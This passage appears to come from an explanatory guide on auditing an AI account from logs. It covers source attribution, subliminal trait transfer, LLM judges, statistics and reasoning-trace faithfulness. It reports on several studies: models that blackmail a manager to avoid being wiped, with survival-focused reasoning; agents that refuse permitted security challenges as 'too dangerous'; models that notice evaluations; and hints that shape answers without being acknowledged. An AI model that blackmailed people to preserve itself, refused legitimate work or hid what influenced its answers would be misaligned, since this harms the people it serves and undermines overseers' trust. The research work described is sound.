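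Even genuine memorisation identifies a source of training data rather than a model, because many developers train on the same public collections. For example, both kinds of Pythia model could reproduce a passage that their two datasets share. A developer can make her data distinctive by planting a canary, such as a random string of digits that appears nowhere else. But she has to do this before training, and the model is unlikely to output the string unprompted, so canaries are much more useful to a tester who can query the model.

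The absence of memorised passages is weak evidence that a model did not train on a source. Models forget much of their training data, especially data from early in training, and smaller models retain less. The prompts may also have been unrelated to the source's subject.

### Traits carried by unrelated outputs

A model's outputs can also transmit its preferences to a model trained on them, even when the outputs seem unrelated to those preferences. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a student model on the teacher's numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats. The effect appeared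 in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues explained the transfer of a preference from teacher to student by supposing that both models start from the same weights. The instruction or fine-tuning that gives the teacher its preference also slightly changes its output distribution, including its choice of numbers. Training the student to match those numbers moves its weights in a direction similar to the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. They found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary.

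Later experiments contradict that. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned small models to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers those models generated, under many training settings. They trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain in those cases. Every row except the last uses Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

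| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates were well above chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights, though it is usually much weaker without them. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they updated all of a model's weights, which suggests that the effect does not depend on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

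A tester with a fixed record needs to know which features of the text carry the trait. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. In Pythia, students trained on the new lists still showed 40% to 92% of the original transfer. For those models, much of the signal is in how often each number occurs, which anyone with the record could count. In OLMo the share was only 5% to 36%, and earlier studies of chat models had found that shuffling the numbers largely removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work that traces most of the transfer to a few divergence tokens, the rare points at which teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

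Counting alone does not reveal the trait, because the tester would also need to know how often the same model writes each number without it. A tester with access to the suspected model could fine-tune one copy on the 20,000 posts and another on similar posts from the unmodified model, then ask both copies about their preferences. A difference in their answers would suggest a trait in whatever wrote the account's posts. The test may identify the trait only approximately, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's preference for one colour also strengthens the student's preference for similar colours.

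The same experiment could in principle help identify the source model, because transfer is usually strongest when teacher and student are the same, but gains for matched and mismatched pairs overlap too much for a single result to identify it. In Tang and colleagues' tests, one student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order, well above the median for students that matched their teachers exactly.

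## Finding behavioural patterns in transcripts and predicting new cases

A tester who has identified the model behind the account may still know little about how the account behaves, because two operators can use the same model for very different purposes. To describe the behaviour, the tester needs rules such as "When someone disputes a post, the account adds a statistic."

Nobody could think of every rule that 20,000 posts might follow, so researchers often have a language model read the posts and propose some. Many of the proposed rules will fit those posts only by chance, so the researchers divide the record in half and use one half to find rules and the other to test them. They have a language model list features of the posts in the first half, then write an exact definition of each feature that seems worth pursuing. A language model scores the second half against these definitions.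 The researchers check which rules still hold, correct for the number tested, and read a sample of posts themselves to see whether the scoring was right.

All the posts from one conversation should go into the same half. Otherwise near-copies of a post can end up in both halves, and a rule that fits one copy will seem to predict the other. Splitting by date also helps, because a rule found in the spring posts that still holds in the autumn is more likely to hold in the winter.

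### Proposing features

One exploratory project tried the discovery step on 100,000 chats with Gemini, Google's family of models. The researchers split each chat into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (its reasoning trace) and its responses. A language model listed 10 to 20 notable features of each part, such as "uses bullet points" or "backtracks in reasoning", without seeing the other parts. The researchers then converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings, and clustered the embeddings. A language model read 100 descriptions from each cluster and gave the cluster a name. This produced about 20,000 features each for user turns, thoughts and responses.

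Some of the features described behaviour that a safety researcher might not have thought to look for. Gemini's thoughts sometimes contained reasoning about how many tokens it could generate or whether a scenario was real or a role-play, and sometimes got stuck in an endless loop. The method needs only text, so it works on a fixed record. But the features are another model's descriptions of that text, with no direct connection to the computation inside Gemini.

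Another way to find features is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a small number of active features. Training tends to make each feature correspond to one recognisable concept. Researchers usually apply sparse autoencoders to the internals of the model they are studying, but can also use embeddings of its text, which any suitable model can produce. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes HypotheSAEs, a method published by Rajiv Movva and colleagues in 2025 that uses such embeddings. The method converts each text into feature values, uses a statistical model to select the features that best predict an outcome, and has a language model compare texts in which a selected feature is strong with texts in which it is absent and state the difference as a hypothesis.

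The 2026 paper adds a way to control for other variables while selecting features. Suppose the account insults people mainly in posts about football. Without the control, the method may return a list of football terms, because they predict insults well. Controlling for topic makes the method search for features that distinguish insulting football posts from polite ones.

Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to compare models. In one comparison, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that Grok-4 asked users for more context or detail much more often than GPT-5, a difference of 45.6 points.

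The choice of method affects which patterns a tester finds. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders and language-model summaries to training runs in which models played Diplomacy, a multiplayer strategy game. The autoencoders picked up fine-grained behaviour such as role-playing, degenerate text and switches between languages, while the summaries captured patterns specific to the game environment. Summarising reduced each game record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condensed 36 of these summaries into one of about 10,000 tokens. This is a compression of roughly 180 to 1, so the final summary could easily omit a brief switch of language.

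Even the same method can give different results on the same data, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported for sparse autoencoders in a 2025 paper that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. So a tester should run the discovery step several times, and shouldn't treat a behaviour's absence from the list of features as evidence that the account never shows it.

*Analyzing long agent transcripts*, by the research organisation Transluce, points out that a single transcript of an AI agent can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes these records especially hard to search by hand. Transluce built a tool called Docent to summarise, cluster and search them. In one case the paper reports, GPT-4o repeatedly failed a task and then began to produce nonsense about "chestnut facts". Docent also exposed a flaw in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks.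 Error messages contained file paths with the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was in an evaluation. A tester who counted only harmful actions would have missed this flaw, which could affect what the count means.

### Defining a feature and scoring it

A short label such as "refuses" is too vague for counting. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, show how a definition develops. They were investigating why agents had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges. In some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals that used different words.

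They then defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal. A language model assigned each transcript to one of them, using Inspect Scout, an open-source program for analysing such logs. A researcher labelled 400 samples for comparison. The language model had an F1 score of 0.998 at detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the model under test but gives these results for Sonnet 4.

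While reviewing the results, Dubois and colleagues noticed that some agents gave up after claiming a challenge was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and checked the revised definition against the same labelled set. A new set would have been a better test, because people tend to adjust a definition until it fits the examples in front of them.

They also list common faults in judges, which are language models used to score text. Some judges continue the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or report content that is not there. Invented content is easier to catch if the judge has to quote the transcript with each verdict. People also need to read some of the transcripts that the judge did not flag, because the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

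When testing a rule about how the account responds to disputes, it helps to hide the other person's message from the judge that scores the replies. A judge that sees an angry message may be more likely to label the reply an insult. If it wrongly flags 5% of polite replies to disputes but only 2% of other polite replies, it will find a difference of three percentage points even if the account never insults anyone. If the judge's error rates are the same in both groups, its errors make a real difference look smaller.

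### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose a judge flags 3% of the 20,000 posts as investment advice. In tests, it flagged 90% of posts that contained such advice, which is its sensitivity, and correctly passed 98% of posts that did not, which is its specificity. Write θ for the true rate, p for the flagged rate, s for sensitivity and c for specificity. The flagged posts are the real cases the judge catches plus the ordinary posts it flags by mistake:

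p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 1.1%

The judge flagged 600 posts, but only about 205 of them contain investment advice. The other 395 or so, about two-thirds, are false alarms. The judge wrongly flags only 2% of ordinary posts, but there are so many false alarms because ordinary posts outnumber the real cases by almost 90 to 1.

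The formula dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the specificity changes the estimate a great deal. If the specificity were 97%, false alarms would account for all the flags and the estimate would be zero, while at 99% it would be 2.2%. A tester who measured the specificity on 200 ordinary posts and found four false alarms would have a 95% confidence interval from about 95.0% to 99.5%, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.7%.

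*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its results. Its judge decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. To get a confidence interval, the researchers applied the formula 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of whole papers and newly drawn values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The tester can do the same with whole conversations instead of papers. The method still assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all the material, which in this study was 65,704 pairs.

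With only 600 flagged posts, the tester could read them all and count the real cases. The tester could then estimate how many cases the judge missed by reading a random sample of unflagged posts, but this sample has to be large when misses are rare. Here, only about 23 of the 19,400 unflagged posts contain investment advice, so a sample of 500 would probably include none.

Another method starts from posts that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an estimator called PPI++:

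estimate = labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all posts − judge's rate on the labelled posts)

Suppose the tester reads 500 posts drawn at random and finds investment advice in six, or 1.2%. The judge flagged 3.6% of these 500 but only 3% of the whole record, so the sample probably contains slightly more investment advice than the record does. λ controls how strongly to correct for this, and the tester chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. For this judge it should be about one-third, so the tester subtracts a third of the 0.6-point difference, which gives 1.2% − 0.2%, or 1.0%.

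Unlike PPI++, the Rogan–Gladen formula can use labels on another model's outputs, provided the judge is equally accurate on both models. This could help a tester who has labelled outputs from a different account. According to the same paper, however, the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

A judge with very low sensitivity can also make a behaviour look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied judges that check AI agents handling customers' transactions and found that they caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing. The paper concludes that we can infer almost nothing about the true rate from a flag rate near zero. If a judge catches only one case in five, the rule-of-three bound for 3,000 posts with no flags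 rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

### Testing many rules at once

Suppose a tester compares replies to disputes with other replies on 20,000 features, and counts any difference with a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. If the account treats disputes like any other message, the tester should still expect 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 false findings. If 200 features really do differ and the test detects 80% of them, the list will contain 160 true findings and about 990 false ones, so 86% of it will be wrong. A language model could probably write a plausible explanation for every finding, true or false.

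The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20,000 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.0000025, and the chance of any false finding is at most 5%. But a threshold this strict also discards many real differences.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings on the list. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest position k at which

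p(k) ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the share of false findings the tester will accept. Everything up to that position counts as a finding. Suppose there are five p-values, 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300, and q is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The first three p-values are below their limits and the last two are above, so there are three findings. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.01 would keep only one, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would keep four.

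Splitting the record makes the correction much less costly, as an example shows. Suppose the second half contains 400 replies to disputes, of which 120 include a statistic, and 2,000 other replies, of which 400 do. The rates are 30% and 20%. If disputes made no difference, the rate in both groups would be about 21.7%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.217 × 0.783 × (1/400 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0226

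The observed difference of 0.10 is 4.4 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.00001. If the tester used the first half to choose the 50 most promising rules, the threshold on this half is 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the rule about statistics passes easily. It would fail if the tester were testing all 20,000 features on this half, because the threshold would then be 0.05/20,000 = 0.0000025.

The tester must choose the 50 rules without looking at the second half. A tester who rewords a rule after seeing how it did there, or tries several definitions of "statistic" and keeps the best, has effectively run more tests than the correction accounts for. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues more generally that researchers who generate many hypotheses should test them with methods designed for testing many at once.

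These calculations treat the replies as independent, but replies in the same conversation usually are not. Features also overlap, so "uses bullet points" and "formats the answer as a list" tend to pass or fail together. A shuffling test can deal with both problems. Suppose each conversation is labelled as containing either disputes or other messages, and none contains both. The tester shuffles the labels among the conversations, tests every feature again and records the smallest p-value. After 1,000 shuffles, the tester knows how small the smallest p-value tends to be by chance. The tester then keeps only the features whose p-values in the real data are smaller than 95% of the recorded values.

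A rule that survives is still only an association. It does not show that the dispute caused the statistic in any single reply.

### How well the features predict new cases

A real association can still be of little use for prediction. The Brier score measures prediction error as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the feature appears and 0 if it does not. In the example above, a tester who predicts a 21.7% chance of a statistic for every reply would score 0.1697. One who uses the rule and predicts 30% after disputes and 20% otherwise would score 0.1683, an improvement of less than 1%.

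The Gemini project tested prediction more broadly. The researchers took the 1,000 commonest thought features and the 1,000 commonest response features, and tried to predict each one from the features of the user's turns. They used logistic regression, which gives every user feature a weight w and calculates

P(feature appears) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w)))

where b is a constant and the sum runs over the user features present in the chat. A weight of 3.2 multiplies the odds by exp(3.2), or about 25.

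They scored the predictions on test data with F1, which is 2PR / (P + R). Precision, P, is the share of predicted cases that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of real cases that the method predicts. Most features were not predictable in this way. The table shows some of the most predictable ones.

| Feature | Part of the chat | F1 | A strong predictor in the user's turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
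| HTTP status codes and errors | Response | 0.89 | References to APIs |
| Portuguese language | Response | 0.85 | Phrases in Portuguese |
| Three-dimensional coordinates | Response | 0.84 | Requests for voxel art |
| Final answer in a box | Response | 0.80 | Mathematical word problems |
| Estimating someone's age | Thought | 0.78 | Identifying someone's gender |
| Exploration modes | Thought | 0.70 | Robotics |
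| Detailed analysis of a pose | Thought | 0.60 | Character development |

Most of these links are obvious. HTTP status codes are the numbers that web servers return, such as 404 for a missing page, and APIs are the interfaces through which programs exchange data, so it is unsurprising that the two go together. It is also obvious without 100,000 transcripts that a model answers Portuguese with Portuguese. The fifth-best score for a thought feature was only 0.53.

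Gemini's behaviour could be predictable despite the low scores. The language model listed at most 20 features for each part of a chat, so it must have left out many that were present, and the scoring counted those as absent. Logistic regression can also miss a behaviour that depends on a combination of two features, because it adds up a separate weight for each.

Chance also limits the score. Suppose a feature appears in half the responses to 2% of prompts and never appears otherwise. A tester who knew which prompts these were could predict the feature for all of them and catch every case, but half of the predictions would be wrong. The F1 score would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A tester can estimate this ceiling from several outputs per prompt, but if there is only one, a low score could result from either a poor method or random behaviour.

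F1 is also lower for rare features, even when a method's error rates stay the same. If a feature appears in 1% of chats, a method that catches 80% of the cases and wrongly predicts the feature in 2% of other chats has a precision of 29% and an F1 score of 0.42. Its F1 score would be 0.88 if the feature appeared in half of all chats.

Broad measures of a model's values also predict behaviour only some of the time. A project listed among the posts of Joshua Engels, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, scored the values of language models and tested whether the scores predicted the models' behaviour on new material. The scores sometimes did in settings unrelated to safety, but not consistently.

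The Gemini researchers suggest a more demanding test for any description of a model. A language model would read the description, which could be very long, and predict the range of responses the original would give to a new prompt. The tester could try this on the account by withholding the last 1,000 conversations, writing a description from the rest, and comparing the predictions with what the account posted in the withheld conversations. The description should also lead to better predictions than a simple alternative, such as showing the predicting model twenty randomly chosen posts.

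### Training a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that the tester trains on the record to imitate the original. The tester might fine-tune an open-weight model on pairs of messages and replies from the account, then send the surrogate new messages. Unlike a list of rules, a surrogate gives a full answer to any input, including ones unlike anything in the record, but it is hard to know when its answers match what the original would say.

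With only one surrogate, the tester cannot tell which predictions are guesses, so the tester trains several, varying the open-weight model, the random seed and the order of the data. The tester then scores each on conversations withheld from training, usually by the average log-probability it assigns to each token the account wrote. If the scores are about equal, the tester has no basis in the record for preferring one surrogate. The tester should compare scores separately for each kind of input, because a surrogate that does badly on 50 replies about money can still have a good overall average.

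The tester next sends the same new input to all of them many times and compares how often each behaviour appears. Let p₁ to p_K be the probabilities that K surrogates give to the possible outcomes. Their disagreement is

D = H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s, where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. Subtracting the average entropy removes the randomness that the surrogates all predict. If every surrogate insults the user half the time, D is zero, since they all predict the same behaviour. If one of two surrogates always insults the user and the other never does, D is 1 bit, the highest value for two surrogates.

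Suppose three surrogates all insult people in 8% of replies to disputes about bridges, a common subject in the record. D is therefore zero, which gives the tester some reason to trust the 8%. When the tester asks them about medicine, which never comes up in the record, their rates are 0%, 5% and 40%, and D is 0.19 bits. The surrogates explain the record equally well but give very different predictions, so the record is not enough to determine how the account would answer medical questions.

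Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the surrogates may share an assumption that the original does not. If they all come from open-weight models that recommend seeing a doctor, they may all recommend it here, even though the account's posts gave them no reason to. They would also agree when given a secret trigger phrase that doesn't appear in the record, since none of them would react to it. Starting from models by different developers makes shared assumptions less likely but doesn't help with trigger phrases.

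The tester can check how well disagreement among the surrogates indicates wrong predictions by holding out a subject that the record covers. For example, they can train the surrogates without any posts about money, then ask them the questions about money that the account answered. Disagreement is a useful guide if it is greatest on the questions where the surrogates' predictions are worst. If the surrogates agree on wrong answers, their agreement on medicine deserves less trust.

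These methods work best with logged pairs of messages and responses. With posts alone, the tester can train a surrogate to write similar posts, but has little reason to expect it to respond to a message as the original model would.

### What a surrogate copies

Imitation reproduces style well. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on the answers of two others, a classifier could tell the copies apart almost perfectly. Imitation can also reproduce more specific behaviour. Anthropic describes AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 undesirable behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. Researchers gave some of these models their behaviour by training them on transcripts that displayed it, a method called transcript distillation. However, they could supply as many examples as necessary. A fixed record may contain only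 two examples of a behaviour in 20,000 posts, which may be too few for a surrogate to learn it.

Traits that the text does not openly show are much less likely to carry over to the surrogate. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, transfer was usually much weaker when teacher and student had different starting weights. A tester who doesn't know the source model will usually have to start from different weights, so a hidden preference will probably be weak or absent in the surrogate.

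A surrogate also contains information from its own earlier training. If the account has discussed only twelve bridges, the surrogate cannot learn from the record what information the original has about a thirteenth. It may still answer in a convincing imitation of the retired engineer, using facts from that earlier training or made-up ones.

The tester can examine a surrogate's weights and activations, but they are not evidence about the original's. Two networks can generate the same text through different computations, like the two machines that both produce the even process. Training rewards a surrogate only for giving high probability to the account's text, however it computes that probability. The tester might find a signal in the surrogate for whether the reader is a beginner when the original has none.

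The surrogate's internals also reflect how the tester trained it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning on narrow subjects. The researchers could tell what the fine-tuning data was about from the change in activations on the first few tokens of random text. Adding that change to a model's activations made it write text similar to the fine-tuning data. An AI agent given this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the fine-tuning than agents that could only prompt the model. The study did not involve surrogates, but fine-tuning a surrogate on a record of posts about bridges would probably leave similar traces. The tester might then find a strong internal signal for bridges and attribute it to the original model, when it came from the fine-tuning.

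## Explaining a single output from its reasoning trace

Rules and surrogates describe what the account tends to do. To explain one post, such as the insult in post 14,212, a tester would most like to see the reasoning trace behind it. Suppose the operator's log includes the traces, and the trace for this post contains the sentence "My instructions say never to back down, so I should hit back." That sentence may not fully explain the insult, though it seems to, because the model might have insulted the engineer without writing it, or something the model never wrote down might have influenced it more.

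The text of a trace can affect the answer because the model uses it as input when generating the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested this by inserting hints into the traces of three open-weight models. Each model answered each of 50 questions 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each of two kinds of hint, and the researchers counted how often an expected item still appeared in the answer. The hints changed the answers, but the models did not acknowledge their influence.

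### Influences that models leave out

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a biased prompt could distort a model's written reasoning without the reasoning mentioning the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found that reasoning models used hints about the answer that their traces did not mention.

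Newer results suggest that the size of the problem depends on the model, the kind of hint and whether the tester reads the trace or the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its answers. Two other models did so in 97.8% of their traces and in about 3% and 5% of their answers. A tester with only the account's published posts would therefore miss almost all of these admissions. Across all the model families studied, models acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving breaking a rule.

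Even the overall rate is uncertain, because it depends on the method used to judge what counts as an acknowledgement. In the same study, a language-model judge rated 69.7% of traces faithful, while a program that combined keyword patterns with a second model rated 82.6% faithful. On hints that invited the model to agree with someone, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points.

These experiments work because the researchers control the hint. They ask the same question with and without it, so they know whether it changed the answer. A tester with a log can't make that comparison, but can use the published rates as a rough guide. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the combative instruction influenced post 14,212. Suppose also that the model mentions an instruction 70% of the time when it has an influence and 5% of the time when it has none. If the trace does not mention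 the instruction, the probability that it had an influence is

0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%

So the tester should be less suspicious of the instruction but can't rule it out. If the trace does mention it, the same figures give 93%. But that result depends heavily on the 5%, and a model may often write down reasons that didn't affect its output.

Some parts of a trace may come too late to affect the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) looked for steps that a model writes after it has committed to an answer. Cutting the trace off at one of these steps was better than cutting it off at a random step, as expected if these steps add nothing. But cutting it off at another kind of step, which the researchers had expected to be essential, was also better than cutting it off at random. Judging a step's importance from its content is therefore unreliable.

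### Testing whether a stated reason mattered

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the reasons models state in their traces by resampling from points partway through a trace. In their fictional scenario, a model works as an email assistant called Alex. The emails reveal that a manager named Kyle plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences suggest that the model blackmailed Kyle to save itself.

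For each of four open-weight reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail, then generated 100 continuations from each sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

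Their first measure is counterfactual importance. To test a sentence S, they keep everything before it and have the model write a new sentence T in its place, followed by the rest of the trace and a response. They keep the runs in which T differs in meaning from S, and compare the responses with those from runs that include S:

importance(S) = D(responses when T differs from S ‖ responses when S is present)

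D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities P differs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a) / Q(a))

where the sum runs over the possible responses a. Suppose there are only two, blackmail and no blackmail, and the model blackmails Kyle in 60% of runs with the sentence. If the rate without it is 50%, D is 0.02. If the rate without it is 20%, D is 0.33. The measure is never negative, so it does not show whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

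This first measure gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. Macar and colleagues attribute this to repetition, because the model often restates a removed sentence a few lines later. They therefore measured resilience, the number of times they had to resample again before an idea stopped reappearing. After each resampling, they search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they resample from that sentence and add one to the score. For example, if the sentence about survival disappears but the model soon writes "I must prevent the wipe", and resampling from there permanently removes the idea, the score is 1.

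The last measure, counterfactual++ importance, repeats the first comparison but keeps only the runs in which the idea is absent from the replacement sentence and everything after it. Self-preservation sentences scored lowest on resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. When they were removed completely, the responses diverged by only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two responses were equally likely, that would change the probability of each by roughly two to four percentage points. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, had a larger effect.

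A single trace shows what the model wrote, and resampling tests whether those sentences affected the outcome. In this scenario, the sentences that seemed to explain the blackmail best had almost no effect on whether it happened.

An effect this small can be detected only by averaging over many sentences. With 100 runs in each condition and a blackmail rate near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is larger than the effect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Eric Bigelow and colleagues that much of the apparent change from one token to the next in such tests is sampling noise. A tester who resamples only one trace can detect a sentence that raises the insult rate from 10% to 50%, but not one that raises it from 10% to 12%.

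The last measure may also exaggerate the importance of plans. It selects runs by what the model wrote later, and a model rarely sends a blackmail email without first planning one. Runs in which the plan never reappears will therefore contain little blackmail, even if the original planning sentence had no effect. Such selection should usually make a sentence look more important than it is, so the low scores for self-preservation are more convincing than the high scores for planning.

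### What removing a sentence cannot show

The low scores do not rule out self-preservation as a contributor to the blackmail. Removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the model's context. A tendency to protect itself could also affect the model's choices even if it writes nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues make a similar point, and say their result is not definitive because they did not examine the models' internals. They still consider it suggestive, since a model may need to write down its goals and conclusions to work through a complicated decision.

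Their evidence also comes mostly from one fictional scenario, and the method may be impractical in some cases. If each of the 80 traces had 50 sentences, 100 runs from each sentence would total 400,000 runs, and every run would need the original model, its complete input and its decoding settings.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

Many earlier studies tested traces by writing new sentences into them. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point, and on-policy if it could have. To make an on-policy edit, they have the model generate many candidates for the next sentence and keep those with the meaning they want, such as doubt or an ethical concern.

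Off-policy sentences, whether written by hand or copied from other traces, had almost no effect on the final decision in the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

A model reads only tokens, so a given sentence has the same effect whoever wrote it. Handwriting and resampling differ in the sentences they supply. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could appear anywhere, and in one case the model continued its discussion of Kyle's keycard. A resampled "However, that's speculative" responded to the idea the model had just proposed, and the model changed its plan. Off-policy sentences chosen with the help of the model's token probabilities still had less effect than resampled ones.

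The researchers also recorded how the text immediately after each inserted sentence changed, including on a set of mathematics problems.

| Scenario | Inserted sentence | No effect | Change of plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Resampled | 7.1% | 87.4% |
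| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Resampled | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In mathematics the pattern reversed, and the model ignored resampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. A tester therefore can't assume that resampled edits always have the larger effect.

Models are also good at repairing damage to their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight models partway through problems in mathematics, science and logic. Their changes included replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, filling it with random characters and adding a false mathematical fact. They then sampled eight continuations. The models usually recovered almost perfectly, though less often when they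 were small or the change came early. Recovery could make the trace more than 200% longer. Paraphrasing the trace did harm even though it kept the meaning, because it removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which help models catch mistakes.

An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the original step did nothing, since the model may have done the same work again. This is especially likely here because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved. The opposite mistake is to credit the earlier steps when a model solves a problem more often by continuing from a late point in a trace, since the model may have benefited mainly from more computation. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* compared continuing a trace with starting again on the same total budget. It found only 1 case in 178 where a point in the trace had value that a fresh start could not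 match.

### The effect of an unmentioned hint

Resampling can also show how an influence works when the model never mentions it. Macar and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model answer each of a set of multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without it. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely, and for each chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

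They then cut each trace after its first sentence, its second sentence and so on. They put each partial trace into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and had the model finish it 100 times. The wrong answer became more common as the partial trace grew longer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. This suggests that the written reasoning carried some of the hint's influence, since otherwise the wrong answer should have been about as common as with no hint at all.

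Suppose the model chooses B 10% of the time with no hint, and 70% of the time after reading all 30 sentences of the trace. On average, each sentence adds two percentage points. No single sentence looks like the cause, and all of them may be true. The hint may affect which fact the model recalls, how it frames a choice or whether it checks its work. In the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint.

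Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, and contrast it with the view that the model picks an answer first and then invents a justification. They note that such hints leave the answer unchanged more than 80% of the time, which suggests that the model is still reasoning about the question. But they chose questions on which the hint worked and selected the traces by hand, so the 40 cases do not show how common this pattern is. They also tested only one model.

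A tester could therefore read every sentence of the trace for post 14,212, find nothing wrong, and still miss the influence of the system prompt. If the model were available, the tester could move the trace into a prompt without the combative instruction and see how often an insult follows. If insults were just as common, the trace would be enough to produce the insult without the instruction, but if they were less common, the instruction must also affect the post in a way that does not depend on the words in the trace.

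### Many traces for the same input

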